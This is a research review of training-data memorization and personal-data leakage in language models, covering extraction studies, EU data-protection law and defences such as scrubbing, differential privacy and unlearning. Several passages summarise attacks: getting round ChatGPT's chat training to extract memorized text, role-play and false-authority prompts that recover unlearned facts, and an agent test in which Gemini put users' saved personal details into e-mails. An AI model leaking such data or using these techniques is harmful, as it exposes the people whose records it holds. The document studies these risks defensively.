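Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches for relevant documents and adds them to the query. An earlier study by Zeng and others suggested that this can reduce leaks from training data, perhaps because the model relies more on the added documents. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues, 2026) checked whether the same texts leak with and without an added document.

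The researchers took about 50,000 passages from web pages and measured how likely each of three models was to continue a passage's opening with its next 32 tokens. They tested each passage alone, after a related document and after an unrelated one. They counted a passage as extractable if the log probability of its continuation was above −16. This is a low threshold, because at exactly −16, someone sampling at random would need about 6 million attempts for an even chance of getting the continuation.

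The next table gives the results for Llama 3 8B with a related document. The last three columns are calculated from the published totals and overlaps.

| Tokens of the passage in the query | Extractable alone | Extractable with document | Both | Only alone | Only with document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 116 | 95 | 88 | 28 | 7 |
| 64 | 384 | 387 | 361 | 23 | 26 |
| 128 | 659 | 672 | 635 | 24 | 37 |

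Adding a document reduced the number of extractable passages by 18% when the opening was 32 tokens long, but slightly increased it at 128 tokens. Most of the passages were extractable with or without the document, and this overlap grew with the length of the opening in all three models.

Most of the passages that changed status were already close to the threshold, but the probabilities of a few changed a lot. Given three lines of a Keats poem, Llama assigned the correct continuation a probability of about 6 in 10 billion. Adding a document about words for someone who loves silence raised this to about 1 in 6,700. The document did not contain the continuation, so the model had probably stored it but needed a better prompt.

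The study doesn't control for cues. One of the passages that became extractable only with a document has a continuation that repeats sentences from its opening, so copying could explain that result. This is a bigger problem for judging how much the model has memorized than for comparing the same passage with and without a document.

These results mean that a hospital whose assistant fetches leaflets before answering cannot rely on the leaflets to prevent leaks. Someone who has most of a clinic letter could probably still recover a strongly stored detail. Testing the model without leaflets would also miss details that come out only with the right leaflet. Different questions bring up different leaflets, so ordinary use varies the documents much as More and colleagues did deliberately. The hospital would need to test the complete system with many different documents, and also test the model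 without them, because a search may return nothing.

The wording around the query can affect measured memorization more than the documents do. When Satvaty and colleagues put the opening of a text in a user's message and scored the continuation as the assistant's reply, measured memorization fell sharply in all three models. A test that uses only the chat format could therefore underestimate what someone could extract by having the model continue the text directly.

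### Which findings conflict?

Some of these findings seem to contradict each other only because they measure different things. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on letters that contain the e-mail addresses of 1,000 patients. Of these, 950 resemble the patient's name and 50 are arbitrary. A tester counts how many addresses come out correctly:

| Type of address | One query each | At least once in 100 varied queries | Control model, 100 varied queries |
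|---|---|---|---|
| 950 based on names | 95 | 300 | 290 |
| 50 arbitrary | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| All 1,000 | 96 | 306 | 290 |

In tests on one model, a single query succeeds 9.6% of the time on average, and a persistent attacker, which is closer to a worst case, succeeds 30.6% of the time. For addresses with no cue, the success rate is 2% with one query and 12% with 100.

The low-cue results of Luo and colleagues correspond to the 2%, and the identifier results of More and colleagues correspond to the 30.6%, so the first can be near zero and the second large without contradiction. The 12% matters most for the patients with arbitrary addresses, but none of these studies combined varied queries with a test for cues to measure its equivalent.

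Two studies disagree about how to interpret a correct answer to a single query. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* treats every exact match as memorization, while Luo and colleagues conclude that cues explain most such matches. Both studies gave the model the text before a real identifier and used greedy decoding, so they can't both be right about the same kind of match. The results for addresses outside the training data favour Luo and colleagues, at least for their own models. It is still unclear whether cues also explain Pythia's much higher success rate.

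### Do tests with control models answer the cue objection?

The 2024 experiment by Pinto and colleagues largely avoids counting guesses as leakage. Its control model had the same cues as the original, so subtracting the control's results also removes guesses based on cues that a search for shared characters would miss. For example, PaLI-3 could still name animals from their pictures after all the text was removed from a page. Donut and Pix2Struct also recalled answers from pages with all the text removed, and shared characters on the page can't explain those answers.

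The 2026 experiments by Schwarzschild and colleagues answer the objection more completely because they used random codes, which can't be inferred from the rest of a record. In the screenshot tests, the researchers also scored control examples that the models had never trained on. The effect went beyond small changes in ranking. In the e-mail test, after 16 appearances with the code missing from the input, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights often wrote the whole code under greedy decoding.

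Comparing a fine-tuned model only with its base model, as Furukawa and Oprea do, partly answers the objection, because a model also learns the dataset's address formats during fine-tuning.

The two controlled experiments show that models can recall details without cues, so guessing can't explain all leakage. But both involved fine-tuning, and one used invented secrets, so they don't show how many of the 66 identifiers that Pythia reproduced were recalled from pretraining. To find out, researchers could measure the cue for each of the 483 identifiers, then give the same queries to an equally capable model that wasn't trained on those identifiers.

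## Do deployed chatbots reveal personal data, and what follows in law?

Most tests so far measure what someone can deliberately extract from a model. Asking a chatbot ordinary questions can produce very different results, because companies train chatbots further to hold conversations and refuse some requests.

A 2023 experiment on ChatGPT showed that chat training can hide memorized text without removing it from the model. When researchers first tried to make the chatbot reproduce training text, only 0.02% of the tokens it wrote belonged to 50-token passages that they could find in a large collection of web text. They then found a way around the chat training and extracted more than 10,000 different passages of training text with about $200 worth of queries. Of 15,000 outputs that they checked for personal details, 16.9% contained memorized personal identifiers. This rate comes from an attack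 on an old chatbot, so it doesn't show how often ordinary users saw such details.

### What models reproduce when nobody is trying

Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, distinguish between a model's capability to reproduce training text and its propensity to do so. Testers measure capability by trying to extract the text, while propensity is the model's tendency to reproduce it without such an attempt. They tested three models whose training data is public, so they could search it for everything the models wrote. Comma has 7 billion weights and was trained on openly licensed English text. DFM Decoder is Comma after further training, mostly on Danish text. OLMo 3 has 32 billion weights and comes from a different developer.

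Each model received five kinds of prompt:

- nothing at all
- one common word, such as "The"
- an everyday sentence
- a sentence from a source outside the training data but similar to it
- the first 50 tokens of a training document

The last one measures capability, and the others measure propensity. The researchers removed any sentence that appeared in the training data, so that none could act as a prefix test by accident. They collected 10,000 outputs for each kind of prompt and counted those containing a run of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data. The ranges below cover four comparisons because the researchers checked DFM Decoder against both its English and its Danish data.

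| Prompt | Outputs with a long copied run |
|---|---|
| Everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| Similar sentence | 1.4–2.8% |
| Opening of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| Nothing | 1.9–41.4% |

To compare a propensity result p with the capability result c for the same model, they calculate

propensity score = p / (p + c).

A score of 0.5 means the model copies as much without elicitation as with it. OLMo 3 produced the 41.4% with no prompt and about 9.0% when given the opening of a document, so its score is 41.4 / (41.4 + 9.0) = 0.82. For the everyday and similar sentences, the scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.22. Because the score is a ratio, two models with the same score can copy very different amounts.

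The 41.4% is less alarming than it looks because the text that models copied without a prompt was mostly licences, code and templates that occur many times in the training data. Of 100 matching outputs that the researchers inspected from OLMo 3, 72 were code or coding exercises. But repetition doesn't explain all the copying, since 6.6% of Comma's outputs without a prompt, and 5.1% of its outputs when given the opening of a document, contained a run of text that occurs only once in the training data.

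The results for everyday sentences are the closest to normal use, and they are fairly reassuring for a single answer. Over ten answers to each sentence, 3.3% to 7.2% of the sentences led to at least one long run of copied text.

None of these models is a chatbot, though, and Barmina and colleagues warn that chat training could make models more or less likely to copy training text. They also didn't test prompts that mention a document's subject without quoting the document, which is what someone asking about Tessa Varndell would probably write. They counted copied text of any kind, not personal data specifically. If a chatbot answered a question about her with only "6841", their 50-token measure would miss it.

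### What GPT-4o associates with a name

Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, did ask about particular people. They built a tool that tests what a model links to a person's name, covering 50 attributes from eye colour to criminal convictions. In their main study, 303 adults in the EU used it to check GPT-4o, which is an old model by now. Participants chose which attributes to test and judged whether the answers were right. Overall, 45% of the model's top answers were correct, but the share varied enormously:

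| Attribute | Correct |
|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 94% |
| Sexual orientation | 84% |
| Native language | 77% |
| Eye colour | 72% |
| Place of birth | 38% |
| Home | 29% |
| Occupation | 7% |
| Date of birth | 4% |
| Height | 0% |

The model also got none of the nine medical conditions or four phone numbers right.

The study's headline result is that eleven attributes reached 60%. One was the number of people the participant had killed, where seven of eight answers were correct, presumably because the number was zero. For most people, someone who knew only their first name and likely country could correctly guess several of the others.

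The researchers argue that GPT-4o was doing more than naming the most common answer, because it was often right about blue eyes as well as brown ones. Their method weakens this argument. The tool gives the model a sentence with its last word cut short and asks for the complete word. Some sentences end with the first two letters of the participant's true answer, and others with a random pair of letters. For someone with blue eyes, some queries therefore end in "bl", which is a strong cue. The random pairs always include a vowel, so "bl", "br" and "gr" can come only from a true answer.

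The scoring compares each completion with what the model writes about "this person", which should remove part of the advantage. But it also favours frequent answers, so some may remain. A better control would repeat the queries with the same two letters and a stranger's name. If the model were right just as often, the participant's name would have contributed nothing.

Other results also point to inference from names. Accuracy was 50.3% among participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, and 28.4% among the rest. Accuracy was also higher for details that participants had seen or put online (60.8%) than for other details (32.2%). That difference could be a sign of recall, but it could also arise because some attributes are easier to infer than others. Gender was usually online and is easy to infer from a name. Occupation was online for 83% of those who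 tested it, yet the model got only 7% right.

The evidence of recall is much stronger for famous people. GPT-4o and GPT-5 gave dates of birth with a precision of at least 83%, far above what guessing could achieve even with the first two digits supplied. These dates are public and appear on many web pages. Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in a follow-up, *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, that correct outputs alone can't show whether a model recalled the information or guessed it.

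Participants considered only 4% of the outputs a privacy violation and were unsure about another 9%, yet 72% of them wanted models to erase or correct personal data generated about them. The mild reactions may reflect what people chose to test. In a separate survey of 155 people, phone numbers, home addresses and medical conditions caused the most concern, but fewer than 3% of the tool's users tested their phone number or a medical condition. Their reactions to correct guesses about details such as hair colour therefore don't show how people would feel about a leaked diagnosis.

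The tool also queries GPT-4o through its programming interface, which has fewer safety filters than the ChatGPT website. Staufer and Morehouse therefore say their results may be an upper limit on what a website user would see, although adding a city or job to the name could make the model more accurate.

### What developers report

Google has tested several of its own models for memorization. For the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), its researchers sampled passages from across the training data, gave the models 50 tokens of each and checked whether they produced the next 50, either exactly or with small differences. Software that detects possible personal information found none in the outputs that counted as memorized. The *Gemini 2.5* (2025) report gives the same result for the Gemini 2 models. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports that a test on about a million passages detected no memorization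 in a model Google trained with a method that limits the influence of any single example.

The detection software tends to flag too much, so finding nothing is meaningful. But it examined only outputs that matched a 50-token passage. If a model reworded most of the Varndell letter but still gave the correct reference, the output wouldn't count as memorized, and the software would never check it. The test also doesn't try to find the best query for a particular person, and it can't show what a model fine-tuned on a hospital's letters would reveal.

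### When a trained model counts as anonymous

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data and not to anonymous information, so a company has a strong interest in showing that its model is anonymous. In September 2024, the Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to have the regulation applied consistently across Europe, whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB answered that it is not, and that national authorities have to assess each model individually.

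Some models can't be anonymous because they exist to provide personal data from their training, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice. Any other model is anonymous only if both of these likelihoods are "insignificant" for every person whose data went into the training:

- the likelihood that someone extracts their personal data directly from the model
- the likelihood that someone obtains it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident

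An authority has to consider every means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify people from the model. What is reasonably likely depends on the cost and time involved, the available technology, what other information a person might already have, and who can reach the model. A model that anyone can download may need to withstand more kinds of attack than one that only hospital staff can query. A filter on the model's answers may make queries safer, but it doesn't protect against someone who has the weights.

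The company has to supply the evidence. The EDPB advises authorities to look at how the company chose and prepared the training data, whether it used privacy-preserving training, and how it tested the finished model. Passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks in that test. If the authority isn't convinced by the documentation that the company took effective measures, it can find that the company failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

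If a model fails the anonymity test, the GDPR applies to it, so the company needs a legal basis for using it and has to respect people's rights over their data. Failing the test doesn't by itself make the model illegal. Anonymity matters most when a company trained the model unlawfully. If the company then makes the model truly anonymous, the EDPB considers that the earlier breach shouldn't affect the model's later operation. If personal data remains in the model, authorities have to decide case by case whether the breach makes later use unlawful too.

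### Do the weights contain personal data?

Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* denies that a model contains "a copy of" its training data. It describes memorization as the ability, in certain cases, to generate such data from statistical information. The European Data Protection Board takes the broader view that personal data can remain "absorbed" in the weights in mathematical form, and that this encoding doesn't matter if someone can extract the data by reasonable means.

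These positions conflict less than they seem to. The codes in the bank experiment weren't written out anywhere in the weights, yet the model could rank many of them first. That result fits both Google's description and the EDPB's. The legal test depends on whether someone can recover the code.

A company has a better argument when a control model gives the same answer just as often, as with the asthma clinic in the Varndell letter, but that argument fails for the digits 6841.

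Guesses can still matter legally once a chatbot displays them. The GDPR defines personal data broadly, and the EDPB mentions inaccurate data that a model has inferred statistically. Staufer and Morehouse recommend treating any consistent answer about a named person as personal data, true or not. On that view, a chatbot's guess that Tessa Varndell has asthma would be personal data even if the model's weights held nothing about her. Telling recall from guessing therefore matters more for the legal status of the model than for that of a particular answer.

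*Your name tells GPT-4o more about you than you think* (2026), a trade press article from PPC Land, reports several steps by European courts and regulators. In April 2025, the Irish data protection authority opened an inquiry into the use of EU users' data from X to train Grok. In May, a German court allowed Meta to train AI on public profile data, accepting that the company had a legitimate interest in doing so. That month, the Dutch authority set out conditions for AI models, including that developers obtain their training data lawfully. In November, the European Commission circulated draft amendments to the GDPR that could make it easier to rely on legitimate interest for AI.

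As PPC Land describes them, these steps mainly concern whether companies may use personal data for training. A company could have permission to train on someone's data and still produce a model that contains it. The article cites researchers at the University of Tübingen, who concluded in June 2025 that language models themselves qualify as personal data. That goes further than the EDPB, which accepts that some models may be anonymous.

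### Which measurements bear on the legal test

The EDPB names types of attack that a company might test against, but its test for anonymity sets no percentage below which a likelihood is insignificant. The technical literature can supply evidence on most parts of the test:

| Part of the legal test | Relevant measurement |
|---|---|
| Direct extraction from the model | Exposure, or another measure based on the model's probabilities |
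| Deliberate queries | Removed-answer tests with many attempts, compared with a control model |
| Accidental disclosure | Propensity tests with realistic questions |
| Other information a person may have | Tests with the redacted record, with a few facts, and with only a name |
| Cost and time | Number of queries and guesses needed |
| Finding out whose data was in the training set | Membership tests |

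The last row matters even if nobody can recover any missing details. Anyone who could show that a letter about Tessa Varndell was in the asthma clinic's training data would learn that she had been a patient there.

The likelihood must be insignificant for every person, which is the hardest requirement to satisfy because most studies report averages. Suppose a hospital trains a model on letters about 10,000 patients, and a tester recovers three patients' random digits. The average success rate is 0.03%, but those three patients have no protection. Median exposure can hide such cases too.

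If the tester checks a random 1,000 of the 10,000 patients and recovers nothing, the result is still statistically compatible with data being recoverable for up to about 0.3% of patients, or 30 people. The hospital would do better to test every letter, or at least to test the records most likely to leak, such as those repeated most often in training.

A model's propensity to reveal personal data and its capability to do so both matter to whether it is anonymous, because the EDPB includes data that people obtain by accident as well as on purpose. A low propensity can't make a model anonymous if someone could extract the same details with modest effort. A good average score doesn't protect each individual either. Barmina and colleagues say that their scores don't correspond to legal thresholds, and that a low score isn't evidence that a particular document is safe.

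A control model helps an authority interpret all these results, but the hospital shouldn't simply subtract the control model's successes and ignore them. If both the hospital's model and the control model can work out a patient's illness from a redacted letter, the redaction may be inadequate. The hospital could then have a data protection problem with the letter it released, even if its model had memorized nothing.

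### Is memorization the wrong privacy problem to study?

One objection to this research is that it covers a fairly small part of the privacy problem. Staufer and Morehouse complain that most evaluations emphasize word-for-word extraction, although partly correct and invented details can also harm people. For example, a false claim that someone has a criminal conviction could damage their reputation even if the model recalled nothing about them.

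AI agents that act on a user's behalf create another risk. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) tested whether Gemini would disclose details from its saved memory of a user when it sent e-mails to other people. Of the details tested, 71% appeared in at least one e-mail, although nobody had supplied them in the conversation that led to it. The disclosed details included home addresses and health information. The researchers call the test a proof of concept, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often this happens in everyday use. Still, the test revealed much more personal information, with much less effort, than the attacks in the masked-record experiments.

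Barmina and colleagues say they focus on near-exact copying because it is the most harmful form of training-data leakage and because established methods can measure it. The second reason is stronger. A four-digit code or a diagnosis can do more damage than a long copied passage, and a 50-token measure could miss both. But researchers can check an output against a known record, while it is much harder to decide how often a chatbot's inferences about people are unfair or harmful.

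The objection is probably right for most users of a public chatbot, who have more to fear from what they tell the chatbot, and what it then infers or passes on, than from one web page in its pretraining data. It is much less convincing for patients whose hospital fine-tunes a model on their letters, since they may never use the model and can't control what it learns. The risk of recall also lasts for as long as copies of the weights exist. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* describes the release of weights as irreversible, and anyone who has downloaded a model can keep testing it with attacks that didn't exist when the company published it.

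## Which defences work, and at what cost?

A hospital can try to prevent recall by changing its letters before training, by changing the training examples or algorithm, or by altering the finished model. Only changing the letters before training can keep a detail away from the model altogether.

### Removing duplicates

Deduplication removes repeated copies of a record from the training data. Suppose staff saved the Varndell letter three times while correcting typing errors. Lukas and colleagues found that leakage from GPT-2 was roughly proportional to repetition, so keeping only one copy should cut the average leakage of details like those in the letter by about two thirds. Deduplication has few drawbacks for the hospital beyond the computing time needed to find near-copies.

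Deduplication doesn't eliminate the risk. Lukas and colleagues found that identifiers occurring only once could still leak. It also leaves details that recur in different documents. Ten separate letters to Dr Hallam about Tessa Varndell aren't duplicates, but each one trains the model again on the link between patient and doctor.

### Scrubbing names and numbers

Scrubbing software looks for names, dates, addresses and other identifiers and replaces them with placeholders. Lukas and colleagues combined two programs that covered 21 kinds of identifier and scrubbed the court cases before fine-tuning GPT-2 on them. Their attacks then recovered practically no names. But they used the same software to scrub the data and to recognise names in the results, so any name it missed would have stayed in the training data and would not have been counted if an attack recovered it.

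In one test on clinical records, detection software found 97% of names but only 80% of care unit numbers. If a hospital's software found only 80% of its reference numbers, it would leave 2,000 out of 10,000 in the records.

Scrubbing also makes the model less useful. In the court cases, it raised perplexity on new text from 9 to 16. Much of this increase came from losing the identifiers, since the ordinary model's perplexity was 14 when the researchers masked the identifiers in its output.

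Furukawa and Oprea tested how scrubbing personal details from training data affects a model's usefulness. They scrubbed their medical and legal conversations with Presidio, a free program from Microsoft. Perplexity hardly changed, rising from 2.37 to 2.47 in the medical data. But some tasks need personal details, such as editing an e-mail that contains the user's own address. On these tasks, the model trained on scrubbed data wrote a reply without placeholders only 64.3% of the time in the medical conversations and 84.8% in the legal ones, while the ordinary model always did. Replies without placeholders counted as successes even if the details in them were wrong, so the real loss may be larger.

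The software still missed nearly half of the locations. It also masked some medication quantities because they looked like dates of birth, so a hospital letter could lose useful medical information and still contain identifying details.

### When scrubbing strengthens recall

Experiments by Schwarzschild and colleagues imply that redacting a detail only from the input makes the model more likely to store it. Scrubbing software does this by accident whenever it removes a detail from the input but misses it in the target.

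Suppose a hospital trains a model to turn notes into letters, and both contain the patient's reference. Software for detecting these references finds 80% of them, and its errors in the notes are independent of its errors in the letters.

| Reference in the notes | Reference in the letter | Share of examples | What training rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | Removed | 64% | Writing a placeholder |
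| Missed | Missed | 4% | Copying the reference |
| Missed | Removed | 16% | Writing a placeholder |
| Removed | Missed | 16% | Storing the reference |

With 10,000 examples, the model would have to store 1,600 references to predict the letters. If the hospital had scrubbed nothing, the model could have copied all 10,000. In practice, the software would often miss the same reference in both places, so the share in the last row would probably be smaller.

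The hospital can avoid most of this by removing a reference from both the notes and the letter whenever the software finds it in either. The model could then copy only the 4% of references that the software missed in both.

Another option is to put the same invented reference number in the notes and the letter. The model could still learn to copy, and any number it stored would be false. Lukas and colleagues warn that replacing a person's details with the same substitute everywhere lets someone link the records and identify the person from the combined information. Inventing a new number for each letter would avoid that particular link.

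### Training the model to report a missing answer

Pinto and colleagues added training examples instead of removing details from existing ones. They paired every page, question and answer in the training set with a second example that had the same page and question, but with the answer covered and "ANSWER NOT PRESENT" as the target. These inputs resemble the redacted inputs in the bank experiment, but here the model lowers its loss by giving this target, so training no longer rewards it for supplying the covered answer from memory.

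They compared this with three alternatives: rewording the question, adding a random six-digit string before it, and adding one after it. The ranges in the table cover all three. The scores use the same spelling-tolerant scale as before.

| Model | Answers recalled, alternatives | Change in score | Answers recalled, answer-absent training | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donut | 26–38 | −3.1 to −12.5 | 2 | +1.2 |
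| Pix2Struct Base | 28–40 | −1.9 to −12.9 | 0 | +3.4 |
| Pix2Struct Large | 25–37 | −2.0 to −13.8 | 0 | +2.1 |
| PaLI-3 | 3–9 | −3.2 to −8.1 | 0 | +1.5 |

Without a defence, Donut recalled 63 answers. With the alternatives to answer-absent training, it still recalled at least 40% as many and was less accurate. Answer-absent training removed nearly all of the recall and made the model slightly more accurate. The extra examples probably teach a model to check the page before answering.

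The protection also held for most queries that the researchers hadn't included in training, such as reworded questions, rotated pages and pages with no text. Donut recalled at most six answers in any of these tests. Two tests with brighter pages each produced one personal detail. Pix2Struct Large and PaLI-3 never recalled more than four answers, none of them personal.

These tests checked only the model's written answers, so they can't show whether the model had stopped storing the details or had only stopped outputting them. Pinto and colleagues say that better attacks might still succeed. Measuring exposure would help to show whether the details are still stored.

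They also point out that a refusal could reveal membership. Suppose the hospital's model says that the reference is missing when given Tessa Varndell's blanked letter, but guesses a number when given a letter from outside its training data. Someone could use the difference to find out that she was a patient. If the model refuses equally often for both kinds of letter, a refusal doesn't reveal whether a letter was in the training data.

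The method roughly doubles the number of training examples. It suits tasks in which the answer should appear on the page, and would be harder to apply to a model that writes letters from incomplete notes. Such a model might be trained to leave a blank for the secretary to fill in, but Pinto and colleagues didn't test that.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can change the result of training. A training method M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set O of possible results,

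P(M(D) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ O) + δ.

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure. Suppose a model trained without the Varndell letter has a 1 in 10,000 chance of answering 6841. With ε = 2, adding the letter can raise that chance to at most about 7 in 10,000, ignoring δ. With ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so the limit is almost 30%, which is a weak guarantee for a four-digit code. Actual leakage is often far below the limit, so researchers also test how much a model leaks.

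The usual training method has two additional steps. It first calculates each record's gradient gᵢ, which is the change to the weights that the record calls for, and clips it to a maximum length C:

clipped gᵢ = gᵢ × min(1, C / ‖gᵢ‖)

It then adds up the clipped gradients in a batch and adds random noise in proportion to C before updating the weights.

Suppose a batch has 64 letters, with C = 1 and noise of about 1 in any given direction. If every letter pushes the weights by 0.5 towards better grammar, the total push is about 32, which easily exceeds the noise. Only the Varndell letter pushes towards 6841. Its push might be 5 before clipping, because the digits are so hard to predict, but clipping reduces it to at most 1, which the noise can easily hide.

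Suppose that 20 letters in the batch contain her home address. Clipping limits each letter separately, so together they can still push the model towards the address with up to 20 times the strength allowed for one letter, and the noise no longer hides this. The formal guarantee also weakens. For a fact in k records, the factor e^ε becomes e^(kε). With ε = 8 and only three letters, that is about 26 billion, which is too large to offer meaningful protection.

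A hospital could treat all letters about one patient as a single record. But her address might also appear in letters about her children, and Lukas and colleagues note that the number of letters sharing such a detail is often unknown. Protecting a larger group of letters also requires more noise, which makes the model less accurate.

#### What it prevented in GPT-2

Lukas and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large with C = 1 and ε = 8. These are their results for names in the court cases:

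| | No defence | Differential privacy | Scrubbing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on new text | 9 | 14 | 16 | 16 |
| Names extracted | 23% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Names reconstructed from text on both sides | 18% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Names chosen from 100 candidates | 70% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Membership score (0.5 is chance) | 0.96 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.5 |

Scrubbing removed the names but left records recognisable as training data, while differential privacy hid which records were used in training but still leaked some names. The researchers never saw a model trained with differential privacy leak an identifier that had occurred only once, which fits the explanation about repeated facts.

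With the defence, the extraction rate stayed near 3% for all three sizes of GPT-2 tested. Without it, the rate rose from 9% to 23% with model size. The remaining 3% may include guesses, since the rate did not rise with size and only about 3% of the names that the private model wrote came from the training data. The 8% success rate with 100 candidates is harder to attribute to guessing, because random choice would give 1%.

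#### A comparison on hospital records

The most direct comparison of training methods is *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, the 2026 study of Munich discharge summaries. Besides differential privacy, Szep and colleagues tested three methods that act on the identifiers themselves:

- Unlearning lowers the scores of selected names in the fine-tuned model's own predictions, then trains the model to match the altered predictions.
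- Regularization applies the same kind of correction during fine-tuning.
- Preference training shows the model pairs of continuations and trains it to prefer the one with identifiers masked.

The table shows the number of names recovered in the enhanced prefix test, which supplies the name's first letter. The task score measures how closely the model's follow-up plans match the doctors' plans. Figures for the fine-tuned versions of the smaller model are averages over several training runs.

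| Method | Names, 1B model | Task score | Names, 8B model | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no fine-tuning | 25 | 0.523 | 83 | 0.399 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 45.6 | 0.719 | 48 | 0.739 |
| Differential privacy | 27.3 | 0.701 | 50 | 0.715 |
| Unlearning | 29.0 | 0.700 | 51 | 0.635 |
| Preference training | 31.0 | 0.721 | 3 | 0.701 |

In the smaller model, differential privacy removed nearly all of the increase in memorization due to fine-tuning. The base model already got 25 names right, and the average was 45.6 after ordinary fine-tuning and 27.3 with differential privacy. Szep and colleagues conclude that even the best methods reduce direct memorization by only about 40%, but that figure counts the names the base model already got right. The increase also depends heavily on one unusual run that recovered 91 names. Without that run, ordinary fine-tuning averages about 34.

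Preference training did best in the 8B model, where the count fell from 48 to 3. The base model's count was 83, so the method must have suppressed guesses as well as any stored names. The model most likely learned to avoid writing names in this setting, which helps against this test but doesn't show that it forgot anything. In the smaller model, combining preference training with differential privacy didn't give the advantages of both.

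Regularization failed badly. In one run with the smaller model, it raised the number of recovered names from 91 to more than 6,800, although only 142 of them were distinct, apparently because the model had begun to repeat a few names.

The researchers applied unlearning to one set of names and tested the model on another, which is an unusually hard test. Suppressing some names did little to protect others, but this result doesn't show whether unlearning protected the names it targeted.

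Differential privacy can also lower task performance far more than the table shows. On the much smaller set of pathology reports, it cut the task score from 0.86 to 0.55, even though the ordinary prefix test had recovered no names from the undefended model.

### Unlearning facts after training

Unlearning is meant to make a trained model behave as if it had never been trained on certain data. A hospital might use it when a patient asks for her letters to be removed. Retraining the model without the letters is more reliable, but it is expensive, and Borkar and colleagues found that it can make other people's details easier to extract.

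In a paper published in August 2026, researchers at Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst recovered facts that models had been told to forget in up to 84.3% of tests. Microsoft Research announced the work on 30 November in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026), and eSecurity Planet reported the figure in December in *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026).

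In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion weights on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors. They then tried to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Two of their six methods changed only what the model received with each question. These did poorly on the standard tests, especially with more authors to forget. The other four changed the model's weights. NPO, SimNPO and AltPO train the model away from the original answers, and RMU disrupts its internal representation of the questions and answers.

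A standard score, where 1 is best, compares the model's behaviour with that of a model trained only on the remaining authors. With two authors to forget, SimNPO scored 0.999, NPO and AltPO both scored 0.919, and RMU scored 0.765.

The researchers next asked 40 questions about those two authors in eight ways, including role play, false claims of authority and multiple choice. A second language model wrote the prompts and revised them when they failed. A third gave each answer a leakage score from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted any score above 0.2 as a successful attack.

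| Method | Standard forgetting score | Answers counted as leaks |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

The headline figure of 84.3% is for the method that also did worst of the four on the standard score. The other three had figures nearly as high, and even direct questions succeeded 77.5% to 82.5% of the time.

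Some of these answers must be recall. In one case, the model reproduced a long, specific sentence about how an author's parents had influenced the author's writing, which it could hardly have guessed. Two other successes, an author's gender and a birthplace that could be inferred from the author's surname, are weaker evidence because the model could have guessed them.

The automatic scoring adds more doubt, because it was right for seven of the ten answers that one of the researchers checked by hand. Two of the three errors were invented answers that the judge had counted as leaks. One gave the wrong occupations for both of an author's parents and still scored 0.739. The researchers didn't put the same prompts to a model that had never trained on the two authors, so nobody can tell how many leaks such a model would appear to have. The experiment is good evidence that unlearned facts can come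 back, but 84.3% isn't a reliable estimate of how many did.

#### Other languages and other ways of reading the answer

When Gupta and colleagues translated the questions into seven languages, only 2.95% of the answers counted as leaks. This rate may understate the leakage, because the translated questions were plain ones and the test counted words shared with a reference answer instead of using the judge. If the reference was in English, a correct reply in Arabic or Japanese could share almost no words with it. The leak rate was zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese and highest, at 10%, in German. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) used a multilingual version of the same fictitious authors and found that the verdict on whether unlearning had worked could depend on the language. It tested mainly one method, so the two results may both be right.

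Unlearning can also fail when a question is reworded in the same language. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026), models made many errors on the questions used for unlearning but far fewer on differently phrased questions about the same claims.

A model can also keep a detail in its probabilities after it stops writing it. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that gave nonsensical answers when asked for postcodes, and so appeared to have forgotten every one. The researchers recovered 97% of them by restricting the model's output to tokens relevant to a postcode and taking the most probable one at each step. Suppose the model gives a nonsense word a probability of 0.99 and the digits 6 and 2 probabilities of 0.004 and 0.0001. Ordinary greedy decoding writes the nonsense word, but decoding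 restricted to digits writes 6.

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) objects that many tests feed new information into the model, which makes it hard to tell what the model had already stored. This criticism is fair for prompts that contain part of the answer, but less convincing for the postcode test, which supplies the format of the answer but not the postcode.

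Removing one fact completely may not protect a patient if related facts remain. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) found that models could infer seemingly forgotten facts from related knowledge. If a hospital removed Tessa Varndell's diagnosis but left mentions of her inhaler and her visits to the asthma clinic, the model could still infer that she has asthma.

### Filtering the output

An output filter checks a model's answer before the user sees it, and a developer can add one without retraining the model. Furukawa and Oprea point out that a filter restricts what the model releases but leaves the memorized details in the weights.

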